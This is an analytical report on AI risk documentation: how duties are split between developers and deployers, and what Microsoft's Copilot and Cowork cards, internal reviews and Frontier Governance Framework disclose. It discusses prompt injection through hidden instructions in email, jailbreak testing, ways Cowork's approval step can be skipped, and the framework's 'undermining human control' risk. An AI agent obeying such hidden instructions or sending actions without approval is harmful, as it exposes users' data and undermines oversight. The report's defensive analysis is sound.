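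However, developers do not know what those thousand companies will build. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can predict or reduce the risk from every change others make to their models. They also warn that rules aimed only at developers could lead them to restrict customers too much, and could leave regulators unable to step in when a developer's measures fail. Supporters could answer that a developer doesn't have to foresee every product. It could test the model in a few common situations, such as a prompt containing several clients' emails, and publish the error rates. Deployers could then look for the situation closest to their own. This would improve on today's cards, but it would help least with unusual products, whose deployers have the greatest need for guidance.

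Others would put the duty on the company that ships the product, which chooses the instructions, tools and users. Early drafts of the AI Act tended towards this approach because, as Teichmann recounts, they covered only finished applications. The main difficulty is that deployers may not know enough about the model to recognise its risks. The reply is that a company can measure how often its product fails without knowing why, much as a carmaker can test brakes bought from a supplier. Another difficulty is that deployers are numerous and varied, and Williams and colleagues point out that regulation can burden small companies disproportionately.

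That reply is persuasive for common failures but not for rare ones. Suppose a product puts one client's figures into another's letter once in every 10,000 drafts. A deployer that checks 1,000 drafts has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.905. At 100,000 drafts a month, about ten would contain the mistake, and customers would either catch them or send them. A small company can rarely check enough drafts to find the problem before release. A developer could test at that scale, but it would need the deployer's instructions and realistic documents.

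Teichmann would divide the duties according to four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The more control a company has over a system's design or operation, the more responsibility it should bear, and duties should go to whoever can reasonably foresee a harm and prevent it. A developer can foresee that its model might produce disinformation or help with malware, so it should deal with those risks before release. Only the organisation using the product can make sure a person is watching it. BSA, a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, also wants a company's duties to depend on its role. It argues that a developer can describe how it trained a system but usually cannot see how customers use it, so each company should be responsible for what it knows.

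The case of the misdirected letter shows the weakness of this approach. The developer can foresee that its model sometimes confuses material in a long prompt. Microsoft can foresee that Copilot will sometimes retrieve emails about two clients at once, and the accounting firm can foresee that a busy employee will send a draft unread. Each controls part of the problem, so each could document its own part accurately without anyone estimating how often the letter goes wrong. Dividing the duty by role also suits companies that would rather not answer for the whole problem, although that doesn't make BSA wrong about who knows what.

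Defenders of a divided duty can reply that one company could still be responsible for the final document. CoSAI's principle of one accountable party for each component could extend to the combined product. The deployer is the obvious choice, because only it can run the whole product before release. The deployer would need a right to information from the developer, and the customer would still have to check its own folders and working habits.

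Williams and colleagues favour a more gradual approach. They recommend voluntary guidance for both sides and rules that make developers reduce the risks from later changes to their models. They want governments to regulate the companies that make those changes only where the companies could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Possible duties include testing a modified model for dangerous new abilities and reporting incidents. The proposals cover companies that modify a model, which can include adding tools and other software around it, but not those that use one as it is. Copilot arguably counts as a modified model. But the proposals are mainly meant to stop people from making a model more dangerous or weakening its safeguards, so they would do little about an assistant that works as designed and occasionally writes to the wrong client.

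Article 25 offers a more direct model for that case. If its rule on written agreements covered ordinary office assistants as well as high-risk systems, Microsoft could insist on receiving the error rates it needed, and its suppliers would have to agree with it on what to provide. The drawback is that developers would have many more questions to answer, and small deployers would have to know which questions to ask.

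## Microsoft's transparency notes and application cards for Copilot

Microsoft has no general legal duty to disclose Copilot's risks, but it has published documents about them since 2024. For a customer such as the accounting firm, these documents are the main public description of the finished product. They cover what Copilot is for, which uses to avoid and what Microsoft tested, but not how well Copilot did in any of the tests.

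### From notes to cards

Microsoft announced its transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 September 2024. *Now available* (Summers, 2024) called it a "simple, central document" on how the product connects language models to the Office apps. The note covered grounding, red teaming, legal considerations and the need for human review. Summers also described it as a step towards certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certifiers want evidence of a sound process, which may be one reason the note's successor has so much about procedure.

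On 17 February 2026, Microsoft retired the note and moved its contents to an application card. The division between application cards and platform cards resembles the structure of Microsoft's revised internal standard, which has separate parts for models, platform services and applications, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026*. Microsoft also uses the new format beyond the Office assistant, for example in a set of application cards for its security products.

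Consumer Copilot still has a transparency note, which Microsoft (2026) updated on 10 November. An earlier version (Microsoft, 2026) is dated 18 August, so the company revises the note fairly often. In the November version, Microsoft uses a new name for the card for organisations, "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)". The card's February text still had the old name, and Microsoft may have changed more than the title since then.

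### What the Microsoft 365 Copilot card contains

The February card has a fixed order, which Microsoft also follows in its other application cards. No part of it contains a test result.

| Part of the card | What Microsoft provides | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Five examples, such as summarising a chat or drafting an email | Description |
| Models | Examples: the GPT-4 and GPT-5 series, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Description |
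| Limitations | Seven limits, and three warnings about risky uses | Description |
| Quality evaluations | What Microsoft measured, the types of test question, and who or what scored the answers | Method, no results |
| Risk and safety evaluations | Nine named tests and a paragraph on how Microsoft ran them | Method in outline, no results |
| Safeguards | Filters, standing instructions, references to sources and others | Description, with one sample instruction |
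| Advice | Recommendations for customer organisations and their staff | Description |

The accounting firm's use is ordinary, since Microsoft gives drafting emails in Outlook as an example of what Copilot is for. Microsoft is vaguer about what counts as good performance. It says Copilot should perform as users expect, and declines to define performance as accuracy because two people can disagree about how useful the same output is. That reasoning is fair for the tone of a letter, but whether a figure belongs to the right client is a matter of fact, so Microsoft could count how often Copilot gets it wrong.

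The quality evaluations come closer to the firm's concern. Microsoft tested Copilot on factual questions, tasks involving several documents, summaries and typical office scenarios, and had a language model judge the answers. One measure was groundedness, which is whether the source material supports what Copilot writes. Microsoft describes poor answers, such as those with unsupported claims or irrelevant citations, but does not report how often Copilot gave them. Even a good groundedness score might not reassure the firm. If Copilot retrieved emails about two clients and put the first client's figures in a letter to the second, a judge that checked only for support could pass the letter, because the figures would still have a source.

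Four of the nine risk and safety tests cover offensive or dangerous content: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. A fifth covers protected material, such as copyrighted text. Two more cover direct jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around Copilot's rules, and indirect jailbreaks, which are prompt injections. Another looks for security flaws in code that Copilot writes. Microsoft doesn't define the ninth, "ungrounded attributes", in the card, but in its testing tools the term refers to unsupported guesses about a person, such as their emotional state.

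Microsoft ran these tests with text prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Language models and classifiers scored the responses, with manual testing where needed. The quality tests included images, but the safety tests apparently did not. The card lists the code test by name only, with no description of its method. For indirect jailbreaks, the card includes no information on whether Microsoft hid its attacks in emails, attachments or web pages. A security officer would want to know this, since Copilot reads all three.

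Microsoft ran the evaluations with Copilot's safeguards switched on but left the results out of its documentation. The omission matters because they would describe the product that customers use, which a model card cannot do.

Microsoft publishes neither the number of attempted attacks nor the share that succeeded. Without the number of attempts, even a statement that Copilot had passed would mean little. If *n* independent attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, so the rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 failed attacks or 0.1% after 3,000.

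### Limits, safeguards and advice

Six of the seven limits Microsoft lists for Copilot are practical and would apply to most office software, such as the need for an internet connection, slow responses at busy times and unsupported languages. The seventh covers nearly everything that could be wrong with what Copilot writes, including bias, stereotypes and unsupported statements. Microsoft acknowledges that AI services are "fallible and probabilistic" and that it cannot block all inappropriate content.

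The three warnings about risky uses are more helpful. Microsoft tells customers to avoid uses that could seriously injure someone, such as diagnosing patients, and uses that could affect a person's legal status or access to things like credit, housing or work. It also asks them to think carefully before using Copilot in high-stakes fields such as finance. But further down the card, Microsoft advises customers to "exercise caution" when using Copilot for the same kinds of decision it told them to avoid. An employer who wanted to rank job applicants with Copilot could read the card as advising against it or as allowing it with caution.

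Microsoft gives more space to grounding than to any other safeguard. It presents grounding as a way to reduce invented content, but admits that a summary of several sources may include information that none of them contains. Copilot therefore cites its sources where it can, so that users can check. The card also covers filters, the system prompt, notices that the user is dealing with AI, and buttons for sending feedback, which the customer's administrators can review. Microsoft does not say how often any of these measures works. It also lists no defence aimed specifically at hidden instructions, though it tests for them and presumably has one.

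Some of the advice is sound. If a customer uses Copilot in a decision about someone's job or loan, Microsoft wants the people affected to be able to understand the decision, appeal it and correct their data. Other advice is about getting more out of the product, such as letting Copilot consult the web and connecting it to further sources like customer databases. Microsoft points out that Bing handles search queries under different terms, but not that an attacker could leave instructions in any new source. The advice meant only for customer organisations is to use three reporting tools for usage, adoption and business value, none of which would help a firm count Copilot's mistakes.

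### Where the card sends readers for the models' limits

For known limitations of the models' output, Microsoft refers readers to two documents. One is its own transparency note for Azure OpenAI, the service through which companies use OpenAI's models in their own software. Copilot customers have to work out which parts of that note apply to a finished product. The other is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Microsoft names a different Claude model, Opus 4.5, in its application card.

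The February card soon referred to models from an earlier generation. According to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default*, GPT-5.6 became the preferred model in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork in July 2026, two months after Microsoft had made Claude the default in several of them. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed in September.

The hosting also changed. In February, Microsoft described OpenAI's models as coming from Azure OpenAI. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft would access GPT-5.6 both natively and through OpenAI's own API. According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the models that OpenAI itself operates were off by default from 9 July and turned on automatically on 24 July unless an administrator opted out. A note about Azure OpenAI presumably doesn't describe the service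 that handles requests to the models OpenAI operates.

A single list of models is hard to keep current when they change this quickly, and Microsoft presents its list as examples. But Microsoft manages those models and knows which ones are in use, so it could keep a dated page that links to the developer's document for each.

### The consumer note

Microsoft's consumer note for Copilot attributes the product to models from "Microsoft, OpenAI, and other model developers" without naming any model, so the statement will stay true through many upgrades. However, a user who wants to look up the limits of the underlying model can't tell from the note which document to read, or even that Anthropic might be one of the developers.

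In other respects, the note is more detailed than the card for organisations. Microsoft says that testers attacked the underlying models with and without extra safeguards, then attacked Copilot as a whole before its release. To measure the risks they found, Microsoft gathered conversations from human participants and from an automated system that generates them. People scored the first examples for each new test, and language models scored later ones. Microsoft updates these tests whenever the product or its safeguards change. The note describes the process fairly clearly but, again, gives no results.

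Microsoft's examples also make the limits easier to understand. If a user translates "He is a nurse" and "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, and then back into English, Copilot might swap the pronouns to fit the stereotype. If a filter treats the word "gay" as a sign of harmful content, Copilot may leave gay people out of legitimate answers. The second example shows that a safeguard can itself cause harm. Microsoft also warns that protections for teenagers won't catch everything, and suggests that some parents may prefer to restrict Copilot or not provide it.

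Perhaps the most important difference is that Microsoft warns people using Copilot at home that AI agents may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions". The February card for organisations doesn't say this in plain language, so readers would have to know that "indirect jailbreak", in its list of tests, means the same thing. For the computer-using agent, which operates a browser or desktop for the user, Microsoft mentions an increased risk to security and privacy and recommends using the administrator's controls, but it doesn't explain how an attack would happen. Home users therefore get the clearer warning, although an attacker would probably find more of value in a company's mailboxes.

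### The Copilot Cowork card

Copilot Cowork can send letters as well as write them, so its risk documentation matters more. It became available to all Microsoft 365 Copilot customers on 16 June 2026, after about three months of preview. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* states that it is off until an administrator turns it on. By November, nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 were using it, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026).

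During the preview, Microsoft answered common questions about Cowork's risks on a short page. It listed four things it evaluated (task completion, response quality, user feedback, and safety and compliance), with one general sentence on the last. Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork, whose text dates from June, is a clear improvement. It has the same headings as the Microsoft 365 Copilot card, but Microsoft adapted several parts to a product that acts on the user's behalf.

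Microsoft again lists nine risk and safety tests for Cowork, but it dropped the one for code and added "unauthorized action execution". For the new test, testers tried to manipulate Cowork into emailing the wrong people, acting without approval or going beyond the user's permissions. These are the right things to worry about in an agent, and the description is more precise than anything in the Microsoft 365 Copilot card. The missing code test matters more now than it did in June, because in November Microsoft released a feature that lets Cowork build apps for a whole team to use.

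The quality tests also suit the product better. For "action accuracy", Microsoft checked whether Cowork used the correct recipients, content and other details when it carried out a task. Of everything in the three documents, this test comes closest to addressing the accounting firm's question about misdirected figures. Microsoft gives an incorrect recipient as an example of a poor result, but it does not publish the score. Nearly all the numbers in the card are about capacity, such as prompts of up to 250,000 characters, uploads of up to 200 megabytes per file, and 50 custom skills, which are instructions that users write for recurring work.

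Microsoft calls the approval system Cowork's main safeguard. Before Cowork sends a message, books a meeting or changes a file, it shows a preview and waits for the user's consent. Microsoft's claim that this ensures Cowork takes no irreversible action without explicit consent is too strong, because a user can select "Don't ask again", and Cowork then skips the prompt for similar actions until the conversation ends. An employee who does this after checking one email has agreed to later emails without seeing them. Microsoft points out that limiting the permission to one conversation reduces the possible damage, but one conversation can include many messages.

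Microsoft states specific limits for Cowork. It may misread a vague instruction, fail to finish a complicated task or produce inaccurate text when the organisation's own data is incomplete. Microsoft does not check the skills that customers write, and other companies supply many of the plugins. But Microsoft again leaves hidden instructions out of the limits, even though Cowork reads incoming mail. Microsoft does warn about them directly on its help page for people who use Cowork with a personal account, and adds: "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf".

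Microsoft's advice to organisations is more practical here than in the Microsoft 365 Copilot card, and an administrator could turn most of it into a checklist. Microsoft recommends starting with a pilot group, teaching staff that they are responsible for what they approve, and finding out what each plugin can read and do before allowing it.

### How the Cowork card fell behind

In the card, Microsoft names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 as examples of the models in Cowork, but in its launch announcement it named Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The card was slightly out of date the week the product launched, at least for the stronger model. Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July, then GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 in a single week in November.

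Microsoft has also begun to use several models for one task. On its automatic setting, Cowork can divide a complex request among smaller agents, each using the model that suits its part, and then combine their work. This feature was in Frontier, Microsoft's preview programme, in November. A mistake in the result could come from any of those models or from the way Cowork combined their answers. No developer's system card covers this combination of models, and Microsoft's June card predates the feature.

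The gap is widest for US government customers. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that the version of Cowork for its government cloud uses only OpenAI models on Azure's government servers. An agency that read the June card would learn that Cowork runs on Anthropic's models and be directed to Anthropic's system cards for their limitations, but none of this information would apply to the agency's version.

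New features have also outgrown the card's account of what Cowork does on its own. ilyagrebnov (2026), in *(Co)work in Progress*, Microsoft's release log for the product, describes two that were available by late August:

- **Event-triggered tasks.** Cowork watches the user's mail and Teams messages and starts work when, for instance, a certain customer writes. It prepares drafts for approval by default, but users decide how much freedom each trigger gets.
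- **Browser automation.** Cowork works in the user's Edge browser and can open billing portals, ticketing systems and other websites.

In June, Microsoft could reassure customers that Cowork stayed within their Microsoft 365 permissions. Those permissions do not control what an employee can do on a supplier's website. With triggers, Cowork may also start reading a stranger's email as soon as it arrives, before the employee has seen it. The version Microsoft tested for the June card did not include the finished forms of website use or triggers, so customers need newer evidence before relying on the card's tests for either feature.

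Data handling can also depend on the model. In the card, Microsoft assures customers that their data stays within Microsoft 365. But when Microsoft offered a preview of Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic kept the data under its own terms, and Microsoft intended the model for evaluation, not production use, according to Microsoft's notice, reproduced in itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*. An administrator who had read only the card would have thought that this data stayed within Microsoft 365.

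### Using the documents in a risk assessment

A risk assessment usually involves identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely it is and judging how bad it would be. Microsoft's documents help most with the first step. The accounting firm could copy the warnings about risky uses into its staff policy, use the stated limits in staff training, and treat the nine tests as a list of problems Microsoft considered worth checking. The firm's knowledge of its clients would help it judge the harm, but it has no figures from Microsoft for estimating likelihood.

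Outside researchers have found similar gaps. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* records that Microsoft described red teaming and named the risks it had evaluated, but lists "None found" for technical guardrails and for containment. The entry is about Microsoft's agents; "None found" would seem harsh for Copilot as a whole, since Microsoft's cards describe filters and approvals. Researchers looking for test results lack figures, as customers do.

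Microsoft could defend leaving the results out. Any rate it published would soon be out of date, and detailed results might help attackers find weak points. The overall rate also depends on how Copilot automatically divides drafts among models. Suppose it sends 70% of drafts to a model that mixes up clients once in 10,000 drafts, and 30% to a model that does so five times in 10,000. The overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 per 10,000. If Copilot reverses the shares, the rate rises to 3.8, although neither model has changed.

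These are better reasons to publish rates with the date, the model and the number of attempts than to publish none. Anthropic released success rates for attacks on its browser agent, with and without its new safeguards, and readers could use them sensibly even though they would become outdated. Microsoft could publish action accuracy rates without helping attackers much.

*Understanding foundation model changes in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (tannerbriggs, 2025), a post on Microsoft's own blog, advised customers not to carry out a new risk assessment when the model changes. Its argument was that a new model does not alter the customer's settings, data handling, the safety systems around the model or the features that users see. Microsoft also reviews and red-teams each update itself.

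This makes sense for the parts of an assessment that concern settings and contracts, and redoing the whole assessment every few weeks would exhaust most organisations. But the argument doesn't cover how the model behaves, which is the part most likely to change. A new model could be better at resisting hidden instructions and worse at keeping two clients apart, even if every filter and setting stayed the same. The same post's assurance about data also held for less than a year. In it, tannerbriggs wrote that OpenAI was not a subprocessor and that this position was consistent across all model changes, but OpenAI has since become one.

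As a reasonable compromise, the accounting firm could keep its existing assessment and rerun a small set of its own test letters whenever Microsoft changes the default model. According to tannerbriggs, Microsoft account teams can supply documentation to customers whose internal rules require a review after a model change. The firm should ask which model Microsoft tested, when, how many attempts it made and how many failed. A small firm may be less likely to get these details than a bank with 50,000 licences.

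## Microsoft's internal reviews of products on licensed models

Microsoft staff review a product before the company publishes its application card, and these reviews produce the test results that the cards leave out. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in September 2026, is the fullest public account of the process. A customer such as the accounting firm can learn from it which risks Microsoft checks for and who checks for them, but not how often the products fail.

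### The two chapters of the Responsible AI Standard

Reviewers check each product against the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rulebook. Microsoft wrote the first version in 2019, revised it in 2022 and added requirements for generative AI a year later. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the latest version, and Microsoft checked its structure against more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

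The new Standard has separate requirements for models, for platform services on which customers build their own products, and for applications. Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents, or products that hold open-ended personal conversations. A team therefore has to work out at the start what its technology can do and which scenario requirements apply. Microsoft can also tighten the rules for agents without rewriting the rest of the Standard.

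The Standard is also divided into a Developer Chapter and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter. The Developer Chapter applies to applications that Microsoft builds, whoever trained the model. It therefore covers Copilot, which runs mostly on models that OpenAI and Anthropic trained. The Deployer Chapter covers only other companies' applications that Microsoft gives to its own employees or offers to the public through its websites and products.

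| What Microsoft does | Chapter that applies |
|---|---|
| Trains a model, such as MAI-Image-2 | Developer, with the requirements for models |
| Offers a service for building agents, such as Foundry Agent Service | Developer, with the requirements for platform services |
| Builds Copilot on models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Developer, with the requirements for applications |
| Builds a custom AI system for one customer | Developer |
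| Gives its staff another company's AI application | Deployer |
| Gives its staff its own Copilot | Developer, though Microsoft says it follows similar practices to those for outside applications |

Copilot Cowork is a borderline case because it includes technology behind Anthropic's agent, but Microsoft lists it among its own applications, which puts it under the Developer Chapter.

Some steps in the Deployer Chapter would suit licensed models well. A team that wants to use an outside application must study the original developer's documentation of the application's capabilities, limits and potential misuse. It must also assess the risks in its own setting, and record what risk remains and why it is going ahead. Where appropriate, it tells the developer about incidents and user feedback. Microsoft may do all of this with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models too, and it says the new Standard makes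 it easier to review a product's components. But its public description of the Developer Chapter does not specify what a Copilot team must find out from a model's developer or report back.

### What the review figures mean

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. It also conducted more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses, almost a quarter of all it has handled since 2019. A use is sensitive if it could foreseeably affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. More than 30% of the sensitive-use reviews involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers.

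The larger figure probably covers reviews that vary widely in depth. Employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and an automated system then directs them to the requirements for the product's level of risk. Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft describes the 2,500 as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. A minor feature in Word and the whole of Cowork could each count as one review.

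Microsoft's central AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. That is roughly one operation for every 25 reviews, though the periods don't quite match, so other teams must do much of the testing. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological weapons.

These are all measures of activity. Microsoft does not report how many products its reviewers stopped, delayed or sent back for changes. It does describe one firmer rule, for Ask Microsoft, an agent that answers customers' questions on the company's websites. The team tests whether the agent's answers are safe and supported by its sources, and halts deployment if the results fall below a set standard. Copilot presumably has to meet similar standards. Knowing what they are would help the accounting firm, even if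 Microsoft did not publish the scores.

Microsoft has published 20 application and platform cards since January 2026. Comparing that number with the 2,500 internal reviews slightly understates how much Microsoft discloses, because many features can share one card. Even so, Microsoft does not publish most of the work behind the reviews.

Researchers at Microsoft's own Sociotechnical Alignment Center found serious weaknesses in common measures of red teaming and in using one AI system to grade another. They warn that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Microsoft relies on language models to score much of the testing in its cards. It has since released ASSERT, a tool that turns written rules for an AI system into tests and is meant to measure behaviour more soundly. Microsoft could use these findings to argue against publishing percentages alone, which might look more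 exact than they are. The findings also give customers a reason to want the method and the results together, so they can judge whether to trust the scoring.

### The Copilot Cowork review

Cowork had to go through a sensitive use review because it can act on a user's behalf. Microsoft does not say which of the three criteria for that review Cowork met. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team to identify the main risks, which were jailbreaks and prompt injection, harmful content, and accuracy and robustness problems. A letter containing another client's figures would belong in the last group.

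Cowork's developers, not the reviewers, then ran the evaluations. They tested whether Cowork avoided harmful output, withstood jailbreaks and hidden instructions, kept to its task and stayed faithful to the relevant content. Microsoft summarises the outcome in one sentence, saying that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" in these areas without losing performance.

Microsoft gives no figures and doesn't say what the resistance was higher than. The baseline could be an earlier version of Cowork, ordinary Copilot, or Cowork before its safeguards were added. The claim would be true if successful attacks fell from 40% to 20%, or from 2% to 1%. Connecting the product to a company's mailboxes would be reckless at a 20% success rate, but might be acceptable at 1% with good approval steps.

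Microsoft doesn't name the model it tested either, so customers can't tell which of Cowork's models the result describes, or whether Microsoft repeated the evaluations for models it added later. Microsoft's own practice suggests that the choice of model matters, since it limits which models its engineers can use in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot when they work on more sensitive code.

The account of Cowork's safeguards is more informative. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, but only if the user "did not already give permission in the initial instructions". This exception should concern the accounting firm. If an employee writes, "Answer the client's question about last year's tax and send the reply," Cowork might take this as permission to send a letter the employee has never seen. In that case, the approval step would not catch the wrong client's figures.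 The firm could test this in a few minutes with an invented client.

Microsoft also acknowledges that Cowork can encounter prompt injection, although the product's card doesn't list this among its limits. Cowork treats outside material with caution and warns the user when it suspects hidden instructions. Its other safeguards include refusing to evaluate an individual employee's performance or to profile anyone by protected characteristics such as race.

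In an endnote, Microsoft explains its general defence against prompt injection. It assumes that some attacks will succeed. Permissions and sensitivity labels limit which files an attacker can reach through Copilot, whatever the model does. Once Microsoft knows of a particular way to smuggle data out, it can block that route completely. As a last resort, the product can ask the user to confirm an action.

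This is a sensible design because most of it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, which varies from one model to the next. It relies on the customer to set the permissions, label the files and read what Copilot proposes to send. It also offers little protection against an honest mistake. The employee at the accounting firm is allowed to open both clients' files, so permissions would not stop Cowork from mixing them up.

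Microsoft says Cowork's preview let the team find real problems and confirm that the safeguards worked, but it does not describe any of the problems. In September, Microsoft repeated its June assurance that Cowork stays within the user's Microsoft 365 permissions, although it had added browser automation between the two statements.

Microsoft continues to review products after release. In 2025, its security response centre received over 11,000 reports, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft decided that 28% of cases were not vulnerabilities. The next largest group, 21.3%, involved information disclosure. Microsoft cautions that the data are noisy, and it does not break them down by product or model. Outsiders found some of the problems, including a flaw in Copilot's audit log.

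### Severe risks in licensed models

Microsoft has a separate policy for the most serious dangers. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in its version of February 2026, tracks five abilities that a model might have:

- helping someone to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- helping someone to carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks;
- completing expert work on its own, including AI research;
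- undermining human control;
- manipulating people on a large scale.

Microsoft first gives a model difficult general tests of skills such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model does well enough to count as frontier, it gets a deeper assessment. Testers use better prompts, extra tools and further training to draw out its full ability, then rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. For cyberattacks, for example, the rating is high if the model would meaningfully help a fairly unskilled attacker disrupt critical infrastructure. Microsoft commits to releasing a model only when safeguards have reduced every risk to low or medium, and senior executives make the final decision.

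This procedure is unfinished for the two newest entries, loss of control and manipulation. Microsoft added them in February 2026 but has not set thresholds, and says it is still researching how to test for them.

The framework does not appear to cover the models that Microsoft licenses from OpenAI and Anthropic and uses without modification. Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development", which means development of its own models. The framework applies to models that fall under the frontier rules in laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and to any model, Microsoft's own or another company's, that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Taken literally, the first condition could include GPT and Claude, since those laws regulate them, but the second condition would then be nearly pointless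 because the most powerful licensed models would already be covered.

The original version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) was less clear about whether it covered OpenAI's models. The policy as a whole was about Microsoft's own models, but the first round of tests applied to any model whose initial training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, with no mention of who had trained it.

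Fine-tuning will seldom bring a licensed model into scope, because Microsoft's threshold is the same as the one in the European Commission's guidelines, and few companies that adapt a model will reach it.

There is a good argument for leaving licensed models out. OpenAI and Anthropic already assess them for severe risks and know them better than Microsoft does. Microsoft would probably learn little by repeating the biological weapons assessment for every new version of Claude, since access to Outlook hardly changes what a model knows about viruses.

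The argument is weaker for cyberattacks and autonomous action, where a model's tools can matter as much as its knowledge. Microsoft accounts for this when it tests its own models by connecting them to whatever tools would make them most capable. It also repeats the first round of tests at least every six months to catch improvements from new tools and fine-tuning. But Microsoft can give Claude access to a company's mail, files and browser without the framework applying, because only fine-tuning can bring another company's model within its scope.

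Other parts of the Standard may fill some of this gap. In its summary of the 2026 report, Microsoft says it applies some of its most rigorous measures to AI systems with the most significant cyber abilities. These could include products built on licensed models. But the published account of the Cowork review lists none of the framework's five abilities among the key risks.

### The joint board with OpenAI

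Microsoft once examined a supplier's models more directly, through a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes it set up with OpenAI in 2021. Microsoft explained in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before its use in a product. Their teams prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board also examined the models' capabilities. It reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

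Microsoft then did its own review of the model inside the product. For Bing Chat, an early assistant that used GPT-4, Microsoft first red-teamed the model with OpenAI, and its own experts then red-teamed the application over many rounds. This is the closest known example of a model developer and a deployer sharing their evidence before a release. The same approach would suit the problem of the misdirected letter well, because OpenAI could explain how its model handles long prompts and Microsoft could explain what Copilot puts in them.

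*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint review board with OpenAI. It also says that in the winter of 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the joint board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which draws on a *New Yorker* investigation of April 2026, adds that the test ran through Bing and that OpenAI had advised against it. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that Microsoft ran the test without clearance, and a joint review is a weak safeguard if either company can ignore it.

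It is unclear whether the board still operates. Microsoft mentions it in neither the 2026 report nor the current framework. The partnership has also loosened. According to OpenAI, the terms agreed in October 2025 leave each company freer to innovate independently, while Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Microsoft also does not describe any such board, or any joint review before release, for Anthropic's models. The two companies may well exchange test results privately. But Cowork launched on Claude, so customers have at least as much reason to ask whether it was jointly reviewed as they had with Bing Chat.

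### What Microsoft documents about its own models

Microsoft discloses more when it has trained the model itself. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, it published a model card and a training data summary for MAI-Image-1, which generates images from text. A California law, AB 2013, also requires developers to disclose information about training data. Microsoft has continued to publish documents for newer models, such as MAI-Image-2.

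Microsoft also describes its tests of these two models in more detail than its tests of Cowork. The team began by filtering violent and abusive images out of the training data. It then tested MAI-Image-1 without any outside safeguards and found that it could produce some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. The team switched on filters for prompts and images, attacked the model again, and added detectors for cases the filters had missed. After further tests on a public benchmarking platform, it made the filters stricter about pictures of children and accepted that they would block some harmless ones.

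For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft staff checked more than 2,000 images by hand and found only "a very small number" that might be harmful. That still doesn't give readers a rate, but they know which model Microsoft tested, roughly how many images its staff checked and what changed as a result. None of this information is available for Cowork.

Part of the difference comes from what Microsoft controls. It can test a licensed model without its own filters, as it did for the consumer version of Copilot. It cannot remove anything from OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, and it may not know what the data contained. But Microsoft's own team ran the tests on Cowork, so it would know the number of attacks and the share that succeeded.

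Microsoft has started to use its own models for some Copilot features, so Copilot's users may soon have more reason to read about them. Its general-purpose model, MAI-Thinking-1, entered public preview in August 2026 after a private preview with selected customers. Microsoft names harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks and the risks of agents as its main concerns with the model. It does not report any test results alongside those concerns or say whether the model has a model card.

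## Apple's documents for features built on ChatGPT and Gemini

Apple's Siri can pass a request to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answers it. Apple also builds its own models with Google's help and presents their answers as its own. OpenAI's safety documents cover ChatGPT's answers, although users can't easily tell which of those documents applies. Google's documents don't cover the models Apple builds, and Apple has published far less about how these models behave than about how it protects the data they handle.

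### When Siri sends a request to ChatGPT

The ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a request that names ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", goes straight to OpenAI. For other requests, Siri's software estimates whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and asks the user before sending anything. Users of the older Siri can turn this confirmation off. Users of Siri AI, the new version that arrived as a beta with iOS 27, have to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before a prompt, photo or file is sent to OpenAI, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

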